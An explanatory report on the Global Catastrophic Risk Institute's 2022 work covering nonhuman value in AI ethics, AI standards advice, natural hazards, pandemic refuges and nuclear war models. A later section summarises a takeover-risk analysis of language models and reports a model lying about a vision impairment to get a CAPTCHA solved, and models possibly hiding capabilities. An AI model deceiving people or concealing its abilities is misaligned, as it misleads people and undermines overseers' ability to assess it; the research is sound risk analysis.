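# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's work in 2022

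## What was GCRI, and what did it plan to do in 2022?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small nonprofit think tank in the United States, founded in 2011 by Seth Baum and Tony Barrett. Its researchers study events that could severely harm human civilization worldwide, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and failures of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and look for ways to reduce the danger. In 2022 it had a team of four, and its plans at the start of the year centred on AI. By the end of the year, the team was wondering whether GCRI should put more effort into talking to the public.

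A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would severely harm human civilization worldwide, whether or not it killed everyone. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The definition includes loss of potential because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, extinction alone does not cover all the cases of interest.

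Researchers disagree about how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, collected thresholds from earlier work: the death of 10% of the human population in one study, 25% in another, and somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths in a third. COVID-19 probably passes the last threshold but falls far short of the other two.

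GCRI's terminology has caused some confusion. Baum (2015) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, that GCRI concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what some people mean by existential risk. In later comments there, he said he suspected that "existential risk" was either a bad term or the wrong thing to prioritise, and that a much wider set of risks than extinction deserves comparable concern. Someone who cares only about extinction can set aside most volcanic eruptions and many nuclear wars, but Baum's view gave GCRI reason to study them.

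### The institute and its people

The founders met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main academic and professional body for people who study risk of any kind. Baum has described risk analysis as the core of GCRI's identity. Quantitative risk analysis means estimating the probability and severity of a harm, usually by breaking it into the steps that lead to it. In 2015, Baum contrasted GCRI with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which he called more philosophical. He saw Oxford's role, roughly, as developing the fundamental theory and GCRI's as making it more applied.

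GCRI describes its job as connecting scholarship with professional practice in government, industry and elsewhere. Much of this work consists of getting to know decision-makers. Baum wrote that research "isn't worth much unless the ideas actually go places." In 2015 he advised anyone worried about AI to meet AI researchers and their funders, ask what they would be willing to do, and listen to the answer. He had been doing the equivalent on nuclear weapons with diplomats and activists at the United Nations, and he was prouder of that than of any paper.

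In *AMA*, an open question session held on the same forum just before 2022, Baum explained how the parts of this work fit together. Research reduces uncertainty about the best ways to lower the risk. Through outreach, GCRI takes the results to decision-makers and learns which questions they would like answered. Community support, mostly advising newcomers, increases the number of people working on the problem. GCRI's annual reports use these three headings and a fourth, "organization development", which is its name for building up its own capacity.

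Legally, GCRI is a project of another charity, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE). SEE is a fiscal sponsor, which means it receives donations on behalf of its projects, files their paperwork and pays their bills. Donors can deduct their gifts from US tax because SEE holds the tax exemption. The Fiscal Sponsor Directory lists SEE's fee as 6.5% of every donation. This arrangement suits groups too small to want their own administrative staff. GCRI also had no physical office, and in 2015 Baum was its only full-time worker. Open Philanthropy, a major funder, listed GCRI as one of seven groups working on global catastrophic risks broadly, when even the largest had budgets of about $1.1 million a year.

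By 2022 the team had grown a little. Baum, the executive director, had studied optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering before earning a doctorate in geography with a dissertation on the economics of climate change. Barrett, the director of research, also held posts at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley and at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. McKenna Fitzgerald, who had joined in 2020 as project manager and research assistant, became deputy director at the start of 2022. Andrea Owe, an ethicist, had started as an intern in 2018 and had worked full-time as a research associate since 2021.

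Robert de Neufville, a political scientist who had been involved with GCRI since 2013 and had directed its communications since 2016, had just left. GCRI decided to wait for things to settle before hiring anyone, so it began 2022 without a director of communications, although public communication would be central to its work that year.

### The plans for 2022

The plans grew out of a year spent almost entirely on AI. GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists nine publications, all on AI and all by several authors, many of them from outside GCRI. Fitzgerald led a survey of projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks rather than a few narrow ones. Her team found more projects than GCRI had counted in 2017, and a shift towards smaller projects and private companies and away from open source.

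Several of the other publications concern governance:

- A paper on certification, in which some body vouches that an AI system or its developer meets a standard, covers seven active or proposed programmes.
- A review of collective action asks how rival developers might avoid a dangerous race.
- A paper on corporate governance goes through everyone with some hold over a company's AI work, from managers and workers to investors, journalists and governments, and concludes that the best results often come when several of these groups act together.
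- A blog post makes the case for corporate governance to readers concerned with the long-term future.

Owe's work produced three papers on AI, nonhumans and the environment. Victor Galaz of the Stockholm Resilience Centre led the ninth publication, which deals with the risks of relying on AI in farming and other environmental sectors.

GCRI expected to continue its existing work in 2022 with modest adjustments. Its research would still include the AI projects that the donor Gordon Irlam had paid for, Owe's ethics research, and various papers with outside collaborators.

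GCRI's outreach plans were more specific. It would keep working on two efforts to write guidance on AI. One was the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Barrett was already active. The other was P2863, a project of the engineering association IEEE to write a recommended practice for how organisations govern their use of AI. Baum and Owe sat on its working group. Baum reasoned in the forum session that governments and standards bodies were setting AI policy at the time, and that the results might stay largely intact for a long time. If he was right, a small group could achieve a lot with a little work, provided it got involved early.

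GCRI planned outreach on AI corporate governance as a new direction. Baum thought the subject had received relatively little attention, especially from people who worry about long-term catastrophe, and he called it low-hanging fruit. His interest came from earlier work on climate policy, since AI and climate change both involve highly profitable activity by some of the world's largest companies.

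GCRI also planned a renewed effort to settle when and how to discuss AGI with policymakers, which it had failed to do in 2021. Telling officials about AGI could help them understand the dangers and act on them, but it could also prompt some group to try to build AGI without adequate safety or ethical standards. Governments are an awkward audience because they develop AI as well as regulate it. GCRI's staff had interviewed knowledgeable people and found that the answer depended on what one expects of future AGI and how one thinks governments generally behave, but they had published nothing.

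A few months before the invasion of Ukraine, GCRI thought it would probably do some policy outreach on international security, including AI and "possibly also nuclear weapons".

Finally, GCRI planned another round of its Advising and Collaboration Program, a yearly open call through which anyone interested in global catastrophic risk could get advice, introductions or project work. The latest round had been the largest so far, with 96 inquiries and conversations with 81 people, and the next might be even larger. GCRI would also repeat its Fellowship Program, which recognized outside collaborators each year for notable contributions, this time with some advance planning.

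GCRI was fairly confident in its plans for 2022. Its work in 2021 had largely matched the plans it published a year earlier, and it saw this as some reason to think it would follow the new plans too.

### What intervened

Russia invaded Ukraine in late February, setting off what GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) describes as a historic nuclear crisis. Extreme weather in many places over the northern summer then brought climate change more news coverage. Late in the year the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed. Its philanthropic arm had briefly been a major funder of work on global catastrophic risk, so the collapse drew journalists' attention to the field itself. GCRI's *December Newsletter* (2022) also mentions the release of new AI systems and the continuing COVID-19 pandemic. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2022) similarly describes the threats to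 humanity as growing and reinforcing one another.

These events put catastrophe, or the people who study it, in the news. Baum wrote in the annual report that the field had grown in recent years, but very few people in it were engaging the public. He saw a particular need for people who could explain how current news relates to global catastrophic risk and suggest constructive responses, which could help motivate wider action. He thought GCRI might suit the role because its staff had worked across many risks and might be able to explain the ideas plainly and handle the online harassment that often comes with a public profile. In the autumn, Baum had already posted long Twitter threads about the risk of nuclear war over Ukraine and spoken to journalists. By December, GCRI had made no firm decision but was leaning towards making public engagement a larger part of its work.

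The argument's claim about growth is sound. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) report considerable growth in the field over two decades in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. The claim that public voices were scarce rests on Baum's knowledge of the field. He was well placed to judge, but he gives no count.

It is harder to assess whether more public voices would reduce risk, and Baum had given a reason for doubt. In a forum comment some years earlier, he observed that AI and most other global catastrophic risks, with the big exception of climate change, drew little attention in US politics, and that this gave expert insiders more opportunity to have an effect. Publicity may bring political will, but it may also deprive a small group of specialists of the quiet access they have relied on. GCRI had also worried that raising awareness of AGI might make things worse, a question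 that remains unresolved. That worry applies much less to nuclear weapons, which every government already knows about. The case for speaking up therefore looks strong for a nuclear crisis and a good deal weaker for AGI, but the annual report does not distinguish between the two.

On the other hand, a crisis may be the one time when people will listen. Baum had made this point about an earlier phase of the conflict over Ukraine, writing, "Never let a good crisis go to waste." He thought the conflict clearly raised the probability of nuclear war, but that it also made international tensions easier to resolve by drawing attention to them.

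GCRI continued its planned NIST and IEEE work after the change of direction. But its 2022 report contains nothing about whether to discuss AGI with policymakers, or about outreach on corporate governance unless the IEEE project counts. GCRI does not say whether it dropped or postponed these items.

### The annual report as a source

Baum wrote the 2022 report as a post on GCRI's website. It covers the year's accomplishments and then the plans for 2023, both under the same four headings, and closes with an appeal for donations. It is a self-assessment written partly for prospective donors. Most of it lists GCRI's papers, talks, conversations and statements. The list is easy to check, but it provides little evidence of whether anyone outside GCRI acted differently as a result.

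The list is mostly reliable where it can be checked against other pages, but it has small errors. Baum dates the National AI Initiative Act to early 2020, but the date in GCRI's own notice about its submission under that law is 1 January 2021. The thirteen "new" presentations include a talk Baum gave to the US National Academies in December 2021, presumably because the previous report had already gone out.

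Outside comment would help, and GCRI has sought it before. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 Updates*, it asked Effective Altruism Forum readers for feedback on its year-end summary. In a substantial exchange on the forum in the same period, Oliver Habryka, who had reviewed a GCRI proposal for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants, said he thought the research was intellectually good but was not confident that it was having enough effect. He was also wary of outreach to policymakers at that stage. Baum replied that people who do no policy outreach tend to be less comfortable with it than those who do, and that GCRI had never had significant funding for the big questions that cut across risks. The 2022 report seems to have prompted nothing similar. The log of the forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* (2020) topic page includes the 2018-2019 updates, Baum's question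 session and the 2022 call for advisees, but not the report.

Baum wrote in the report that GCRI's research in 2022 had focused heavily on AI risk and related ethical issues. But only one of the nine publications he lists deals with AI to any real extent, a survey of the intrinsic value of nonhumans (the value they have for their own sake). The others cover subjects including natural hazards, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and the settlement of space. Irlam had funded a set of AI projects in late 2021, and GCRI was still working on them when Baum wrote the report, which is the most likely explanation for the mismatch.

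## What did GCRI argue and advise about AI in 2022?

GCRI's one AI-related publication of 2022, *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh 2022), is a work of moral philosophy, and AI is only one of its subjects. It surveys the ways in which things other than humans might matter for their own sake. Baum and Owe had argued in 2021 that AI ethics should make room for nonhumans but, as GCRI acknowledges, they had not set out the options for valuing them in any detail, which the survey was meant to do. Mark Coeckelbergh, the outside author, is a philosopher at the University of Vienna. The rest of GCRI's AI work that year consisted mostly of talks and of advice to bodies that write standards and research plans.

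### Ways of valuing nonhumans

A thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is useful for something else. If a tree species is the source of a medicine, people have a reason to protect it. That reason disappears once chemists can make the drug in a laboratory, but someone who thinks extinction is bad in itself still has a reason to protect the species. Owe and colleagues use the term ethical anthropocentrism for the view that only humans have intrinsic value. They reject this view and wrote the survey mainly as a resource for others who do.

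They sort the alternatives in two ways. One is by whether the nonhuman is natural, such as an animal, a forest or a planet, or artificial, such as a machine, a painting or a computer. They draw this distinction for convenience, since people have bred, engineered or reshaped much of what we call nature.

The other division, between subject-based and object-based theories, matters more for AI. Subject-based theories start from the views of moral subjects, which are beings that can hold moral views. Using one requires deciding whose views count, how to find out what they are, and what to do when they conflict. Democracy is the familiar example. According to object-based theories, some kind of thing is good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of it. For example, a follower of Jeremy Bentham would say that suffering is bad even if every voter disagreed.

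A subject-based theory can include nonhumans in two ways. Some may be subjects themselves, since biologists have observed behaviour that looks like fairness and empathy in some animals, and a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to reason about morals. Others count only if human subjects value them. An object-based theory can include nonhumans without meeting either condition, but its supporters have to say which objects count. Owe and colleagues found seven main answers, each with its own difficulties.

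| What has value | An argument for it | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Every organism pursues a good of its own | Nobody can treat all life as equal, because living means exploiting other organisms |
| Wellbeing | Pleasure and suffering matter in whoever feels them | Mass-produced sentient machines could swamp the interests of natural beings |
| Species | Each has a unique history and nothing can replace it | People may learn to mass-produce new species |
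| Ecosystems | No organism survives without one | The good of the whole may override the individual |
| Diversity | Variety realises more of nature's potential | A happy ant and a miserable ant are more diverse than two happy ants |
| Aesthetic quality | A thing might be beautiful with nobody there to see it | Many people think beauty depends on the observer |
| Everything | No clear line separates what has value from what lacks it | If everything counts equally, no action is better than any other |

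The authors coined the name "omnism" for the last view. Its supporters avoid the difficulty by giving more weight to things that are more complex or hold more information.

A hypothetical case shows why the choice of theory matters for AI. Suppose a town of 100 people lets an AI decide whether to drain a wetland for housing, and tells it to follow the residents' combined preferences. Ninety residents are indifferent to the wetland and would each gain a little from the housing. The other ten value the wetland for its own sake. If the AI gives each resident one vote, it drains the wetland by 90 to 10. If it instead weighs how much people care, it still drains the wetland when each of the ninety gains 1 unit and each of the ten loses 5, because the total gain of 90 exceeds the total loss of 50. But if each of the ten loses 10, the total loss is 100 and the AI keeps the wetland.

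The wetland itself has no weight in any of these sums. If the ten residents moved away, there would be no case for keeping the wetland, even though it had not changed. Someone who believes that ecosystems have intrinsic value would call this a moral error. Better arithmetic would not fix it, because the AI did what its designers asked.

The designers also made several ethical choices before the AI began work. Baum (2020) had argued that society has no single combined ethical view for an AI to follow. Designers must decide on standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them). In the wetland case, changing the aggregation rule alone can reverse the outcome.

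### The case against "human-compatible" AI

Owe and Baum (2021), in *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, had already criticised AI ethics for usually ignoring nonhumans. They also criticised slogans such as "AI for people" and "human-compatible AI", the latter from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley. In her summary of the paper (2021), Owe gives these slogans some credit for moving attention away from the narrow interests of developers, but objects that they leave out anyone or anything other than people.

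Owe and Baum's evidence is that they found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, 40 of 45 AGI projects, 38 of 44 chapters of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* and 13 of 17 chapters of another anthology. When the two books did give nonhumans dedicated attention, the nonhuman was always the AI itself. These counts imply that 10 of the books' 61 chapters give nonhumans some attention, but Baum and Owe (2023), in *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*, put the figure at 8 of 34, which is also a small minority.

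Owe made five suggestions. Ethicists should study how to balance human and nonhuman interests, and statements of principle should mention the intrinsic value of nonhumans. Groups choosing AI projects should consider ones that help nonhumans, as Microsoft's AI for Earth programme did. Developers should account for side effects such as energy use, and accept that it is better not to use a system that would do enough harm to nonhumans. Finally, researchers should look for ways to build nonhuman interests into AI designs. She thought this last task especially important for AGI, which might come to dominate human society and even parts of outer space, and which could be a catastrophe for other species even if it served humans perfectly.

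Baum presented the argument to audiences at Berkeley in 2022. On 23 February, he gave a seminar called "Nonhuman-compatible AI" to the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In April, he spoke in a series on value alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values. EA Berkeley listed his talk as *Limits of the Value Alignment Paradigm*.

The short paper by Baum and Owe is probably the best written guide to what he had in mind. It adds a technical objection to the moral one. Russell's approach relies on machines inferring what people value from their behaviour, which may not work for nonhuman values. Baum and Owe note that behaviour is an imperfect guide to human values too, and that nobody can observe the behaviour of people who do not yet exist. They suggest proxy schemes, in which someone or something represents those who cannot speak for themselves, but do not explain how these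 would work in a real system.

*Nonhuman Value* supports this criticism by showing that designers who want to go beyond human preferences can draw on many well-developed theories. It also exposes a weakness in the criticism, because the theories conflict and the 2021 paper takes no position on which nonhumans count or how to weigh them against humans. Owe and Baum make a good case that leaving nonhumans out is a mistake, but they give engineers much less guidance on what to include.

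### Are human preferences enough?

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret reports Russell's reply that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, so an AI that is less short-sighted than people might protect animals better than people do. Russell also doubts that humans could justify building a machine that cares more about animals than they do.

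Surveys give the reply some support. Owe and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which only 4% of adults gave animal welfare no intrinsic value. Another 43.5% valued it less than human welfare, 49.3% valued the two equally, and 3.2% valued animal welfare more. In a separate survey, 81% of US adults said wildlife has intrinsic value. Indifferent majorities like the one in the wetland example may therefore be less common than they sound, at least when people are asked directly.

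People's behaviour can suggest different values from the ones they state. Moret gives the example of factory farming, where humans impose enormous suffering on animals for what he considers the almost negligible benefit of taste. An AI that learned human values from what people buy would reach very different conclusions from one that learned them from questionnaires. This is an instance of Baum's measurement problem, and it is a difficulty for Russell's method, which relies on observed behaviour.

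One possible solution is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which would have an AI do what humans would agree on if they knew more and had longer to think. Moret compares this to extrapolating only the wishes of men. Men might conclude on reflection that women's interests matter equally, but nobody would want to risk women's future on that when a proposal that included everyone was available. He thinks the risk is greater for animals, because people tend to care most about those who resemble them.

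The analogy shows that reflection might fail to protect animals. It is less useful as a guide to design, because women can state their own wishes and a chicken cannot. Owe and colleagues observe that it is easy to infer that a chicken dislikes a cramped cage, but much harder to learn its views on abstract moral questions. A human would probably have to design or act as the proxy, so the process would again involve human judgement. Artificial subjects create a different problem, because if AI systems had votes, anyone who could copy them could swing the result.

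Russell would also reject writing an object-based theory directly into an AI. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that nobody he knows in alignment research plans to install a single universal set of human values, and he regards trying to give AI "values" and "ethics" as dangerous. His caution has some merit, given how many rival theories the survey found. But leaving nonhumans to human preferences is also a choice about standing, and it makes their protection depend on how much people care about them. With the AI of 2022, campaigners could still change people's minds and then the rules, but an AGI that acted on one fixed reading of human preferences might not allow that.

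### Ecocentrism in space

Owe's chapter "Greening the universe" illustrates how even people who agree that nonhumans matter can want opposite futures. GCRI lists it as forthcoming in *Reclaiming Space*, an Oxford University Press book on visions of space exploration. Owe argues for ecocentric ethics and imagines a human civilization that works to establish flourishing ecological communities across the universe.

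GCRI's report describes ecocentrism loosely, in terms of the moral value of all living beings. *Nonhuman Value* uses the word more exactly, for the view that ecosystems themselves have intrinsic value. Supporters of this view argue that no organism can live outside an ecosystem, and that the ties among an ecosystem's parts make the whole worth more than the sum of the parts. The animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan derided such thinking as "environmental fascism" because it could sacrifice individuals to the whole. Defenders answer that nobody has to choose between individuals and the whole.

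The choice is harder to avoid in space. Moret rejects human-only AI ethics as firmly as Owe does, but he lists deliberately spreading wild nature to other planets as one way the future could come to contain astronomical amounts of suffering. He argues that suffering may outweigh everything else in the lives of most wild animals.

The philosopher Tony Milligan also objects, but from the other side. He warns against "life bias" and thinks lifeless landscapes, especially beyond Earth, can be remarkable in morally significant ways. On this view, bringing life to a barren planet would destroy something of value. Owe has some sympathy with this, having argued in 2019 that parts of the universe may have value even if they are irrelevant to humans.

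Baum and Owe suggest "AI for the universe" as a better slogan than "AI for people". It is more inclusive, but someone would still have to tell an AI following it whether to introduce life to a barren planet or leave the planet alone.

### Advice on standards and plans

GCRI's governance work in 2022 was more practical. Nonhumans appear in the stated aims of only one part of it, the IEEE's P2863 project on organisational governance. In its 2021 report, GCRI said that Baum and Owe wanted the standard to address catastrophic risks and nonhumans. GCRI added environmental issues to these aims in its 2022 report.

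A standard of this kind suits Owe's suggestions fairly well, because an organisation's managers decide whether to count a system's energy use or to shelve a system that would do too much harm. But a working group writes its text jointly, so Baum and Owe could argue for their views as members without controlling the result.

At NIST, GCRI had the narrower aim of getting the AI Risk Management Framework to deal properly with catastrophic risk and related topics. Barrett began this work at the start of 2021 with money from Irlam. It went well enough to attract more funding, and he continued it in his two Berkeley posts. GCRI also credits Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, with an instrumental role. By 2022 GCRI described itself as supporting an effort by several organisations, which Barrett led in his Berkeley posts. GCRI deserves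 credit for helping to start the work, but the Berkeley groups deserve at least as much for what followed.

In the 2022 paper *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett and three co-authors made detailed requests, including that developers look for foreseeable misuse and consider catastrophic risks when assessing a system's impact. NIST published the first full version of the framework in January 2023. It advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present until they can manage them. This advice is consistent with what Barrett wanted, but much less detailed than his paper. Many other groups commented on the drafts, so nobody can confidently attribute the wording to him. Companies can also choose not to follow the framework.

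GCRI's third piece of advice went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked the public for information as it updated the government's strategic plan for AI research and development. The National AI Initiative Act calls for regular updates to the plan. The annual report counts GCRI's response among the year's three policy initiatives but does not describe what GCRI recommended.

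### Two later papers

Two 2024 papers by Baum address related questions, but it is uncertain whether either resulted from the AI projects that Irlam had funded.

GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* summarises a paper on how AI systems meant to follow society's values can be rigged. Baum argues that designers can manipulate each of the three choices he had identified earlier. They can exclude groups that disagree with them, ask loaded questions, or count some people's values more than others', much as gerrymandering does. The AI would still appear to defer to society, just as a sham election makes a dictatorship look democratic. Outsiders could also interfere by pressuring the designers or feeding the system misleading data.

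Baum thinks manipulation can be good, as when the women's suffrage movement changed who had standing in democracies. In the same sense, giving animals standing in an AI's decisions would also be manipulation, and its supporters would have to show that it was good. He recommends using ethics to tell good manipulation from bad and governance to act on that judgment. He also suggests that AI ethics might do better to rely on something other than society's combined values.

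The other paper is a risk analysis. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, asked whether language models such as GPT-4 could take over the world with catastrophic results. He compared what theorists think an AI would need for a takeover with what the models could do. The list has six capabilities: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology, and producing economic value. A seventh item is having dangerous goals. His simple model is

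R = P_T × P_K

where R is the risk, P_T is the probability that the AI is able to take over, which depends on the six capabilities, and P_K is the probability that catastrophe follows if it is able to, which depends on its goals.

Baum put no numbers into the formula because he thought the theory was too uncertain. He judged P_T to be low, perhaps very low, based on the evidence at the time. He thought strategizing was the most important capability, and the models were bad at it. In one test, GPT-4 could not write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order. Hackers and scientists used the models as tools, but the models did not carry out hacking or research on their own. They were better at manipulation. In one well-known incident, a model claimed to have a vision impairment to persuade a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. Baum would not put the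 probability at zero, partly because models might hide their capabilities.

He concluded that governments should watch for changes in these characteristics and be ready to act more forcefully, but that more aggressive measures might be unwarranted without warning signs. He based that advice on models from 2023 and early 2024. Models have since become far better at planning, hacking and AI research, so his low estimate is out of date. The changes he wanted governments to watch for are well under way.

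## What did GCRI's studies of nuclear war, natural hazards and pandemics find?

Baum's refusal to put numbers on the risk of an AI takeover is typical of GCRI. Most of the catastrophes its researchers study have happened once or never, so past cases are a poor guide to how likely they are. This difficulty also affects GCRI's 2022 work on natural hazards, pandemics and nuclear war.

### Natural hazards and the survival record

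In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) argues that humanity's long survival is much weaker evidence of its safety from natural hazards than it looks, at least for people who also worry about catastrophes short of extinction. Humans have lived with asteroids, volcanoes and disease for about 200,000 years. Several researchers infer from this that natural hazards are unlikely to wipe humanity out now, while nuclear weapons and other inventions are too recent to offer the same reassurance.

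On extinction itself, the argument he attacks is strong. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes is at most about 1 in 14,000. At that rate, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be

(1 − 1/14,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.0000006

or about 6 in 10 million, and a higher risk would make humanity's survival stranger still. Baum uses a simpler rule for events that have never happened, which divides 1 by three times the number of years on record. It gives about 1 in 600,000 a year. One complication is that nobody would be here to do the sum if humanity had died out, which biases such estimates downwards. Snyder-Beattie's group tried several corrections and found that they made little difference.

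The same reasoning is far less reassuring about the collapse of civilization, because industrial civilization is only about 200 years old. If its risk of collapse were 1 in 100 a year, it would still have had a 13% chance of lasting that long (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13), so its survival does not rule out a risk that high. Baum's rule gives a risk of 1 in 600 a year for a 200-year record, a thousand times the figure for extinction, because the record is a thousandth as long.

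Civilization has also changed how much harm natural hazards can do. Asteroids may strike as often as they ever did, but early humans didn't depend on power grids or global food trade, so they could have survived many impacts that would bring down a modern economy.

How much this matters depends on how bad a collapse would be compared with extinction. Baum calls this ratio w, which equals 1 if a collapse would be as bad as extinction in the long run and is close to 0 if survivors would almost certainly rebuild. Suppose natural hazards have a yearly chance of 1 in a million of causing extinction and 1 in 1,000 of causing collapse. If w is 0.01, collapse accounts for ten times as much expected harm as extinction. If w is 0.0001, it accounts for a tenth as much. Baum does not estimate w and says very little research exists on it.

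He then goes through six hazards.

| Hazard | How often it occurs | Baum's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Natural climate change | Ice ages come and go over roughly 100,000 years | No imminent threat, because greenhouse gases will probably delay the next ice age by at least 30,000 years |
| Pandemics | About a 1.6% chance each year of one that kills 0.1% of humanity | Possibly a large risk, and perhaps larger than in early history |
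| Asteroids, comets and meteors | Small ones explode with the force of a nuclear weapon every few years or decades | Astronomers have found over 90% of the large ones, and none is heading for Earth, but smaller ones might cause collapse |
| Space weather (eruptions on the Sun) | A storm like the one in 1859 perhaps every 100 to 500 years | Nearly harmless to early humans but possibly a high risk to modern technology |
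| Exploding stars | About 3 in a billion each year | Impossible to survive, but too rare to matter much |
| Volcanic eruptions | About 6 in 100,000 each year for a super-eruption | Nobody knows how large an eruption would cause collapse |

Space weather is the clearest example of his point. The 1859 storm disrupted telegraphs, and a similar one today could damage power networks, satellites and pipelines. A thousand years ago it would have hurt almost nobody. Pandemics weaken the survival argument even as it applies to extinction. When people lived in scattered groups, a pathogen could kill one group and spread no further, leaving nothing for archaeologists to find. The same pathogen could now spread around the world.

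Baum suggests that a small asteroid could explode in the atmosphere and start a nuclear war if someone mistook it for an attack. He had documented seven impacts between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some kind of military reaction. The October version of his paper lists this among the natural risks that may be especially large, but that looks doubtful, because Baum (2022) had written in March that correspondence on the subject had made him think the risk was even lower than he had believed. He wrote this in *Early Reflections and Resources on the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

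The paper gives good reason to stop treating humanity's long survival as proof of safety. It gives much less reason to think that natural risks are high, and Baum calls his conclusions tentative and his ranking subjective. Scientists can estimate the frequency of some hazards from geology or astronomy, without relying on humanity's survival record. Even if every super-eruption ended civilization, the chance of one in a given century would be only about 0.6%. Smaller eruptions near important infrastructure, such as Taiwan's semiconductor factories, are more frequent, but their effects are deeply uncertain.

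Jehn and colleagues later cited the paper as a challenge to the idea of "natural" catastrophic risk. They group it with work in which researchers object to assessing one hazard at a time and propose also examining who is exposed, how vulnerable they are and how people respond. This recognizes Baum's framing of the problem but doesn't establish whether he is right about the size of the risk.

### Places that kept COVID-19 out

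Refuges could help civilization survive a collapse. Earlier writers had proposed building them underground, underwater and in outer space. In *Pandemic Refuges*, Baum and Adams (2022) looked at ordinary places that had largely kept COVID-19 out. They define a pandemic refuge as a place that provides safety from a pandemic or avoids significant harm from it. An "open" refuge keeps some contact with the outside world, such as trade, while a "closed" one allows none.

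Baum and Vanessa Adams, of the University of Tasmania, compared the ten most populous countries, ten island nations that other researchers had rated as promising refuges, and the larger Australian states and territories. They picked China and Western Australia for closer study because these had the lowest official case rates. Neither is an island, although earlier research had favoured islands. The figures below are official totals up to 18 January 2022.

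| Place | Cases per 100,000 people | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 0.39 |
| Western Australia | 49 | 0.34 |
| New Zealand | 307 | 1.08 |
| New South Wales | 8,011 | 10.78 |
| United States | 19,553 | 254.90 |

China's official case count is hard to believe. Modellers at the University of Washington estimated about 1,358 cases per 100,000 people, nearly 150 times the official figure and higher than their estimate for New Zealand. But they estimated more than 98,000 per 100,000 for the United States, and their estimate of China's deaths was close to the official number. China may not have had the lowest infection rate, but it had clearly avoided the worst of the pandemic.

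The two places are very different. China is authoritarian, collectivist and crowded, with land borders with 14 countries, while Western Australia is democratic, individualist and sparsely populated. But Baum and Adams found that both had centralized government, the capacity to isolate themselves, strong group cohesion and a determination to keep the virus out. Both also kept trading, and a refuge that can export goods is more useful to the rest of the world than a sealed bunker. Western Australia gets almost half of its economic output from mining, and it was the only Australian state whose economy grew in 2019–20.

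Two successes are weak evidence about what makes a refuge work, especially since Baum and Adams chose them because they were successes. Russia has strong central authority, yet in the same data it had 221 official deaths per 100,000. Baum and Adams recognise that these features still need to be tested statistically across many places.

The Omicron variant then tested both refuges. Western Australia reopened on 2 March 2022, after extensive vaccination and with cases already rising. Baum and Adams count this as a success because the state had kept the virus out until it was ready to handle it. China kept trying to keep the virus out. By April, when Baum and Adams added a postscript, Shanghai was under a lockdown so strict that it was causing food shortages. They suggested that a refuge might not be viable against a virus as infectious as Omicron unless it cut itself off completely.

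In December 2022 China abandoned most of its restrictions, and the virus spread through the country within weeks. Many of its oldest people had not had a booster dose. China had still kept deaths low for nearly three years, but the outbreak shows that a refuge mainly gives a government time, and that its value depends on how the government uses that time. Western Australia prepared for reopening better than China did. Adams had already cautioned in Chik's *South China Morning Post* article on the study, *China and Western Australia hailed as pandemic refuges despite lacking geographic advantage*, that refuges are difficult to wind down and that their harm to health and well-being also matters.

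It is harder to say whether a refuge could survive a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. The authors put the share of known COVID-19 cases that ended in death at 1.9%, compared with 11% for SARS in 2003 and about 15% for smallpox. They expect people to try harder to keep out a deadlier disease. This is plausible, but China was very determined and had enormous powers of enforcement, and Omicron still got in. An open refuge might fail against a virus as infectious as Omicron and far deadlier. A closed refuge could save the people inside but would do much less for anyone outside.

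### Breaking nuclear war into parts

Nuclear war has happened once, in 1945, when only one country had the bomb. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) explains why dividing one war by the 72 years that had passed, for a rate of 1 in 72, gives a poor estimate of the yearly probability. A country that attacks now may face nuclear retaliation, tensions rise and fall, and several incidents may have come close to causing a second nuclear war.

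Their alternative is to break the path to war into steps, some of which have happened often enough to count. They illustrate the idea with an earlier model by Martin Hellman of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962:

yearly rate of nuclear war = λ × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

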